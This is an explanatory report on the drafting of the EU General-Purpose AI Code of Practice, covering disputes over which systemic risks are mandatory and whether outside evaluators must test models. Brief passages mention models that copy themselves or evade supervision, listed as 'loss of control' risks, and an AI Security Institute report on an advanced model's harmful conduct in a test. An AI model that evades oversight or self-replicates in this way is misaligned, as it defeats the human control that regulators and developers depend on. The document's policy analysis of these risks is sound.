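# Civil society and AI safety advocates in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

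## What the Code is, how it was drafted and who took part

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is for "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and place them on the EU market. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks and be built into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code for the AI Office, the European Commission unit that organised the drafting and now enforces the Act's rules on GPAI models. They started in October 2024 and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025.

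More than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants could comment and argue, but the thirteen experts decided the wording. Three disputes continued throughout the process: which risks companies must assess, whether outsiders must test the models, and whether the companies had better access to the drafters than everyone else. All three concern the chapter on safety and security. The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, and rightsholders and AI companies disagreed over the copyright chapter.

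### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about its model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

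Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55* gives providers of these models four further duties (the text is at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, one of the advocacy groups in the drafting). They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not list the risks or settle whether a company may do all the testing itself.

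Legislators left such details to a code of practice under Article 56. The article, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the participants unequal standing. The AI Office may invite all providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". On that basis the AI Office held separate workshops for providers. But the AI Office must also aim for a code that takes due account of the interests of all parties, "including affected persons", which gave advocates a legal basis for pressing their concerns. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have issued binding common rules instead.

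### What signing changes

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office then focuses its enforcement on whether the provider adheres to the Code. Providers can sign or withdraw at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but then they cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

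A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

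The Code is voluntary only in a limited sense, because it serves as the benchmark even for companies that reject it. This gave advocates a good reason to care about its wording. But signing it does not protect a company from being found non-compliant. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states in its preamble that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the second draft kept the phrase. A harmonised European standard, once one exists, will carry more legal weight, because a company that follows it gets a formal presumption of conformity.

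The Commission also insists that the Code cannot create duties beyond those in the Act, so anyone who wanted to add a requirement had to show that it followed from the Act.

### The definition of systemic risk

For the list of risks, that meant arguing from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The European Commission's *Article 3* requires such a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

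Most of the trouble comes from the word "specific", which the definition allows to be read strictly or loosely. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a harm that a much weaker model could equally cause is not specific to those capabilities. For example, someone could use a small, old image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate. The harm is serious, but it needs no frontier capability, so a strict reader would leave it off the list. A looser reader would reply that a stronger model makes the same abuse easier, more convincing and more common, and that this increase is specific to the stronger model.

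The list of protected interests is less ambiguous. It includes fundamental rights alongside public safety and public security, without ranking them. A company cannot argue from this wording that threats to rights are excluded, only that a particular threat does not come from high-impact capabilities or does not spread at scale.

Both camps of advocates could also cite Recital 110. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. The same sentence also includes harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that "systemic" simply means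 "catastrophic". But an example in a recital still has to meet the conditions of Article 3(65), so the recital does not settle what "specific" means.

### The thirteen drafters

The AI Office divided the work among four working groups and chose their chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had answered an open call. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's list with short biographies.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
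|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

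Groups 2, 3 and 4 together drafted the rules on systemic risk, which AI safety organisations were petitioning to change, and several of the groups' leaders themselves had a background in AI safety. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and had since become one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review backed by 30 countries. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while advising a British minister, and Zacherl had helped build the institute's technical teams.

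The rights organisations had weaker connections to the drafters. Only Castets-Renard's biography mentions human rights as a field of research, and she was vice-chair for copyright. Ziosi, in the group on risk assessment, had worked on algorithmic bias and fairness. By contrast, arguments about loss of control reached people who already knew them well. This does not prove that the drafters favoured one side. They served as individuals, and the AI Office had selected them for independence, including the absence of financial interests.

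The first draft listed "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem" among its drafting principles. Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* changed the heading to refer to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". This small change suggests that the chairs were aware of how their wording sounded.

### Three drafts in four months

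The work began with a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions, and an online kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024. After each draft, participants could speak in working-group meetings or send written comments.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
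| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none | none |

The feedback periods were short, and the longest ran across Christmas and New Year. The chairs had three weeks to read 354 submissions on the first draft, rewrite the text and publish it again. In the second draft, they conceded that some passages might be unchanged because they had not got to them yet. An organisation whose proposal was missing could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not reached it, so it made sense to send it again.

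The Code's structure settled with the third draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security. The draft also moved risks from a mandatory list to an optional one. The Commission presented it as the start of the last drafting round, and the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on GPAI models. The timeline on the European Commission's March 2025 page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, shows no later round of written comments. The final text appeared more than three months later.

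The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May. It came out ten weeks late, only 23 days before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. Technology companies had meanwhile been pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, but at that point it refused (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

### Who signed, and when enforcement began

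About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

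Providers had legal duties from August 2025 but faced no fines for the first year. The AI Office also promised signatories that it would treat incomplete implementation as good faith. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

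The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026) reports that it has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

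### Rights organisations and AI safety advocates

The groups that pressed for a stricter Code fell into two loose camps. One consisted of organisations that work on human, digital, consumer or children's rights, including CDT Europe (the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology), ARTICLE 19 (which defends freedom of expression) and 5Rights (which campaigns for children's rights online). These rights organisations were mainly concerned with harm that people already suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and AI-generated sexual abuse material. They wanted the Code to require every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess such harm.

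AI safety advocates worry mainly about severe harm from very capable AI, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. They include the Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. They mainly wanted the most advanced models to be rigorously assessed, including by evaluators independent of the provider. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another of these groups, had the same priorities for enforcement in 2026, telling Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

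The demands of the safety advocates and the rights organisations are compatible in principle, since a code can cover both discrimination and biological weapons. But every risk on a mandatory list creates work for providers, and the drafters had committed to proportionality, which meant avoiding excessive burdens and applying the strictest measures to the most severe risks. That principle suited the safety advocates better, because a single catastrophe is easy to call severe. Discrimination usually consists of a very large number of smaller injuries, and the rights organisations had to persuade the chairs that these add up to a systemic risk.

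## Which risks companies must assess

The rights organisations started from a good position. Measure 6 of the chairs' first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic, the last of which was large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final text, this risk was one of many examples in an appendix.

### Discrimination in the four texts

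The second draft, which the European Commission published in December, kept discrimination on the mandatory list of five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. The chairs wrote that a model could cause large-scale discrimination if companies used it in systems that make important decisions about many people, or built products on it that inherit its bias. They excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

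In March 2025 the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) mentions "risk to non-discrimination" only in a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The final text, reproduced on the unofficial website *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), moved non-discrimination from that list to the types of risk that feed into "a structured process" for identifying systemic risks, but did not restore it to the mandatory list.

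Privacy, CSAM and NCII took a different path.

| Text | Discrimination | Privacy | CSAM and NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mandatory | A further risk that providers "may identify" | An open question to participants |
| Second draft | Mandatory | Providers "commit to considering" it | Providers "commit to considering" them |
| Third draft | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Final text | An example for the identification process | An example for the identification process | Examples for the identification process |

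Only discrimination ever had a place on the mandatory list. For the others, the third draft weakened a promise to consider them.

### The third draft's two lists

The mandatory list in the third draft had four entries:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier to bring about, or more damaging.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
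- **Loss of control:** people can no longer oversee an autonomous model, for instance because it copies itself or evades supervision.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts people's decisions in ways that cause large-scale harm, including through fraud.

The optional list was much longer. Besides discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, it included freedom of expression, major accidents, the environment, financial stability, democratic processes and hateful or false content.

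For each of the four risks on the mandatory list, a provider had to define measurable levels of risk and name at least one that it would consider unacceptable. If discrimination had stayed on the list, companies would have had to decide in advance what level of it was unacceptable. The chairs made these levels optional for all other risks because participants had told them that such levels might not always be appropriate.

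A provider could not ignore a risk it knew about just because the risk was "optional". Measure II.3.1 required it to add any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the provider itself decided which risks met these conditions, and external assessors would look only at the risks it had identified.

### The meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities"

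The chairs defended the change on legal grounds, saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks that meet this condition, which comes from the definition in Article 3(65). The European Commission describes systemic risk in the same terms in its answers about the final Code.

This argument is serious because the Code cannot add duties to the Act. If the definition excludes a risk, the chairs had no power to make companies assess it. Almost any widely used technology can also harm people's rights, so if every such harm from a popular model counted as systemic, the word "specific" would add nothing to the definition. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces alongside the final text, the experts who wrote the safety chapter said they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition.

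Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the Council rejected this reading in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the file. The letter became public on 25 March 2025. Its signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led work on the law in Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. In their view, the chairs had confused which models fall under the rules on systemic risk with which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether the rules apply to it. Once they do, its provider must assess the systemic risks the model poses to society, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators also argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council have agreed.

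Within days, sixteen organisations and individuals, including 5Rights, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, took the same position in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They asked Virkkunen to make sure the list of systemic risks included fundamental rights, CSAM and NCII.

CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) had already set out the objection in more detail. It criticised the chairs for adding a second condition. Once a model crosses the Act's threshold, its provider must also trace each risk to the capabilities that set the model apart. CDT Europe wanted scale to count as well, because a flaw in one model can spread to all the products that companies build on it. It also pointed out that providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd to make providers report such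 harm without also making them look for it beforehand.

The wording of Article 3(65) favours the chairs on one important point. The risk itself must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is not enough for the model to have them. The negotiators relied on the later phrases about reach and effects on fundamental rights, which explain what makes an impact significant. Neither those phrases nor a letter written by negotiators a year after the vote can remove the earlier condition.

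But the wording supports the chairs' list less clearly than they suggested. The second draft had already named this condition among the considerations behind its own list, which included discrimination, and the definition had not changed by March. Harmful manipulation, which stayed mandatory, included large-scale fraud, which hardly requires the most advanced model available.

The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Recital 110 lists discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its impact, using criteria such as the number of users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 fell below the Act's computing threshold, but the AI Office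 could still apply the systemic-risk rules to it. If a model qualified only because of its reach, the strict reading would leave its provider almost nothing to assess.

Some harms to rights may even pass the strict test. CDT Europe cited research on African American English in which larger language models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. In its comments on the first draft, it had cited studies showing that models memorise more of their training data as they grow, which matters for privacy when that data is personal. NCII has a weaker case under this test because a small, old image generator can produce it.

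The definition therefore supports judging each risk on the evidence. But the chairs had put four risks on the mandatory list for every provider and left companies to judge every risk to fundamental rights, even if the chairs could say that Measure II.3.1 followed the definition.

### Models and the products built on them

The chairs stressed that some of the omitted risks were serious, but had found them "better addressed" by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, which are the products companies build on models.

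When a company uses a language model to rank job applicants, whether the ranking discriminates depends partly on the company's instructions to the model, the applicants' data and how much weight recruiters give to the result. The company knows these details and the model's developer may know none of them, so the company is in a better position to test for discrimination and correct it.

CDT Europe went through the laws that the chairs had named and found gaps in all of them:

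| Law | Gap |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules for AI systems | A product can fall outside the categories that carry duties. Even for high-risk products, the duty to manage risks covers only those that the builder can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Authorities judge case by case whether a model falls under the law, and providers largely choose their own safeguards. |
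| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks to rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies only to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess risks to rights. |

The limit on design matters most in the job applicant example. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company that built the ranking tool may be unable to find or remove it. The third draft required providers to document how they checked their training data for bias, but not to share this documentation with the companies building on their models.

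The best argument for assessing CSAM risk at the model level also concerns training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. Outside researchers could find CSAM in it only because it was open. Most developers keep their training data closed, so only they can check it.

The chairs' argument works well for harms caused by a badly designed product but poorly for harms that come from the model itself, and discrimination can be either. That is a reason to divide the work between developers and product builders, but it does not justify leaving the developers' share to their discretion.

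### What companies were already doing

In an explainer quoted in the joint letter, the chairs also said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". These frameworks are company policies that typically describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

Ease of compliance matters in a voluntary code because companies can refuse to sign. A strict Code that no company signs could protect people less than a modest one that most of the industry follows.

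But the existing frameworks were a poor guide to assessing risks to rights. The letter's signatories looked at the nine frameworks cited in the explainer and concluded that only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination, so a Code that also left them out would be easier for those companies to follow.

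Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, had noticed the same pattern in the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) observes that several large developers already had safety policies on the topics in the draft. This made those developers more likely to agree, but it also made it harder for people outside the industry to get their concerns recognised.

Under Article 56 of the Act, the drafters must also take account of international approaches, which provide a different benchmark. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, Recital 110 comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI that covers bias and privacy. Caroli, who worked on the AI Act as a Parliament staffer, was in a position to know this. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio edited while he was one of the Code's chairs, also discusses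 bias, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

The same article describes a workshop for civil society on 24 March, held under a rule against identifying speakers. One participant said requirements on companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This is a single remark, but it suggests that the legal reading was not the only consideration at the workshop.

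### Disagreement among the critics

The joint letter asked the Commission to add risks to the mandatory list. Its signatories could support this request even if they disagreed about the risks already on the list.

CDT Europe thought the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms that were already happening. The AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, and CDT Europe thought the chairs had given too much weight to severity. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks, and it feared that companies would spend limited resources on the wrong risks.

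CDT Europe asked the chairs to add privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery to the list of risks, and to order the list from least to most speculative. It wanted them to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, partly because requiring discrimination to be large-scale could disadvantage small minorities. It was also concerned about free expression, because vaccine research can look much like weapons research and every election campaign involves persuasion.

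Hugging Face went further and tried to shorten the list. Its response to the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepts cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure, but disputes the other three and suggests moving them to the optional list, at least until the next review. It describes loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Hugging Face had its own interests at stake, because many small developers share models on its platform. It argued that these developers could not show due diligence on risks for which scientists had no agreed methods, while large companies could always produce something that looked relevant.

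These judgements date from 2024 and early 2025, and new evidence has emerged since. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined an advanced model's harmful conduct during one of the institute's own tests. The incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

Some AI safety advocates nevertheless supported the rights organisations. The Future Society signed the joint letter, as did Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy. Signing required little compromise, because the letter did not make them choose between the two sets of risks. CBRN risks and loss of control were already on the mandatory list, and the letter did not ask for their removal. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, though that alone is weak evidence of its views.

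### What the final Code requires

The final text keeps the same four mandatory risks and calls them "specified systemic risks". Signatories must also follow a process to identify any other systemic risks that stem from their model. They start from broad types of risk and consider the nature and possible sources of each risk. Examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

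The rights organisations gained something from this. The examples no longer appear under a heading that limits them to "potential consideration", and the possible sources of risk now include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The chairs also made a partial concession on reach. If a risk grows as more people use a model, that growth now counts towards treating the risk as systemic.

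But reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, while being specific to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" one. A provider can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it does not arise from the model's advanced capabilities, and assess it no further. The provider must report on its risk assessment to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, so the office can object.

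Much then depends on how the AI Office interprets the definition. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the experts behind the safety chapter suggested that the Commission issue enforcement priorities limiting the obligations to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their view of the law had not changed, even though they had opened the text to other risks.

The final text improves on the third draft but falls short of the joint letter's requests, because CSAM, NCII and risks to fundamental rights are still not on the mandatory list. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human rights organisation WITNESS found the final text more balanced than the drafts and welcomed a scope that makes it harder for providers to ignore certain risks. It still thought the drafters had put private-sector interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

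People concerned with severe risks had less to complain about. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the Code "pretty state-of-the-art" and praised its lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. By default, companies must manage the four risks that had most worried safety advocates.

The EU has since acted more directly on sexual imagery by banning apps that use AI to create fake nude images of real people. The ban, which the European Commission describes in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated CSAM. This partly supports the chairs, who had recommended acting against products. But legislators had to amend the AI Act to impose the ban, which suggests that the laws the chairs had relied on in March 2025 were not enough.

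## Whether outsiders must test the models

AI safety advocates had less reason to contest the list of risks because the four that worried them most were already mandatory. They mainly wanted someone other than the developer to test each advanced model before release. A company that tests its own model also has to consider its competitors and launch date. An outside evaluator with enough access can check whether the company searched hard enough for dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attempt to break them.

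The chairs' first draft gave the advocates most of this. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes Sub-Measure 17.1, which required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators" could do the testing, and the testers might also review evidence the company had collected. The sub-measure did not define "sufficient", but it made no exceptions.

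### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The advocates could also cite *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts on which measures would reduce the risks of these models. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out, and addresses its recommendations to the people preparing the rules for GPAI providers. Risto Uuk leads the Future of Life Institute's work on EU policy.

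The researchers drew up a list of measures from the literature, tested a longer version on 15 people at a conference in California, and settled on 27 measures. The experts came from AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination and bias. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four risks taken from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose their preferred combination of measures.

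The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work | Experts who thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% | 97% |
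| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 99% |

Third-party audits, incident reporting and risk assessment each had more than 60 percent agreement for every risk, including discrimination, and were the measures the experts included most often in their preferred combinations. Support for audits therefore extended beyond people worried about catastrophe.

It is harder to say how much weight the chairs should have given the survey. About 80 percent of the experts worked in universities or non-profits and only 7.9 percent, or six people, in industry. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Much of the argument over audits concerned whether those conditions could be met. The survey is good evidence that experts outside industry favoured audits, but it did not measure whether audits reduce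 harm.

### The companies' objections

Two position papers in the German parliament's lobby register, neither of which names its author, put the providers' case. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects to the help companies would have had to give evaluators on request, including time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models. Companies were used to giving access to a few selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper recommends that the Code recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws).

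The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, said the third draft made it harder than the second for providers to "self-exclude" from external assessment. It welcomed this change but thought the draft as a whole had become much weaker. LexisNexis, a legal news service, instead described the third draft as narrowing third-party evaluations, with a grace period until November 2025.

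The companies thought the third draft still went too far. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional both before and after release. It would have encouraged assessment before release only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. Since the largest developers employ many of the world's specialists in testing these models, the expertise condition alone would have excused most of those developers.

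The paper's legal argument relies on Recital 114, which allows internal or external testing "as appropriate". The Act contains no explicit duty to hire outsiders, and the Code cannot add one, which is a difficulty for the advocates. But "as appropriate" does not let companies choose whichever they prefer, and it can be read to mean that internal testing is enough for a routine release but not for a model that may help someone build a weapon. A company that disagrees can also show compliance by other means.

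The shortage of evaluators is a stronger objection. Testing a model for biological risks takes people who understand both biology and language models, can keep secrets and are free when the company wants to launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. The forum is an industry body, but the survey's high feasibility scores do not refute this finding, because an expert can consider an audit technically feasible and still doubt that enough auditors exist. But testing organisations have little reason to train evaluators while AI companies can decide each time whether to let them in, so requiring outside tests might itself reduce the shortage.

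The companies also warned that detailed rules would go out of date. Methods for evaluating models were new, and *Key Considerations* objected to fixing evaluators' qualifications before anyone had agreed on standards for them. This is a good reason to keep the Code from prescribing particular tests or requiring evaluators to hold a doctorate, but it has little bearing on whether someone outside the company should run the tests.

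### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

By the summer of 2025, advocates feared that the Code would become even weaker. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society urged the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) to resist pressure from a few American companies. They pointed out that it could adopt a more rigorous Code without those companies' signatures.

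On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes the letter's main factual claim, that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing around model releases".

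There was some public evidence for this. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. But the report concerned only OpenAI, while the letter accused several companies.

CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* summarises what the signatories wanted:

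- **Testing:** mandatory third-party tests for models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release quickly would not decide the result.
- **Updates:** regular reviews of the Code, and an emergency procedure for imminent large-scale threats.
- **Staff:** 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the office as a whole, on the model of the team that enforces the Digital Services Act.

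The signatories also argued that most of the obligations would fall on only a few companies and overlapped with what the industry already did. This is consistent with their complaint that companies were cutting back on testing. A rule requires little change from a company that already uses outside testers, but it may be the only thing that keeps the testers in place if the company is about to stop using them.

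The letter came too late to start a new round of drafting, since the Commission published the final Code 15 days later. In a statement accompanying the text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter supported two of the letter's requests. They asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and they endorsed the target of 100 safety staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the unit still had only slightly more than 40 people a year later. Without enough specialists of its own, the AI Office depends more heavily on outside evaluators to judge the quality of a company's tests.

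### The final rule

The final text made outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own teams. They can skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if they looked for an evaluator early enough and failed to appoint one. An adequate search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no evaluator may still release the model, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

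These exceptions resemble two of the conditions the providers had proposed in *Key Considerations*, namely additional risk and the availability of assessors. The chairs did not adopt the condition about in-house expertise. This mattered because it was the condition the biggest companies could most easily have used.

To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. Those who need access to commercial secrets must agree to protect them. The company must provide adequate access, information, computing power and time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most tests. The text no longer includes the term "non-restrictive" access, but evaluators can still receive versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, which show what it can do if someone removes its protections.

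Measure 3.5 also provides for outside scrutiny after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers who test models without a contract could lose their accounts for doing so, so this measure may matter more to them than the rule on testing before release.

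Beyond the four mandatory risks, the company still chooses which risks to test for. In their joint letter of March 2025, civil society groups had complained that the third draft allowed this.

### One release under the four texts

Suppose a company has sold a model in the EU since the spring of 2025. A year later, the company has a successor that scores slightly higher on general tests and clearly higher on tests of finding software flaws. The company says that its own experts can assess the new model and that the old one has proved safe.

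Under the first draft, a provider would have needed outside testing regardless of its staff or its older model, though it could have argued about how much testing was "sufficient".

If the Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison is right, the company would have had a better chance of avoiding an outside evaluator under the second draft than under the third. It would have had good reason to support the changes proposed in *Key Considerations*, because its own expertise would then have been enough to exempt it from using one.

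The final text is more definite. Whether the company must use outside testers depends on the older model, regardless of the company's in-house expertise. That model can serve as the "safe reference model" because it was on the market before the Code appeared, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must then show, for each risk separately, that the new model creates no materially different danger and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. It may disregard minor increases in score that do not materially raise the risk.

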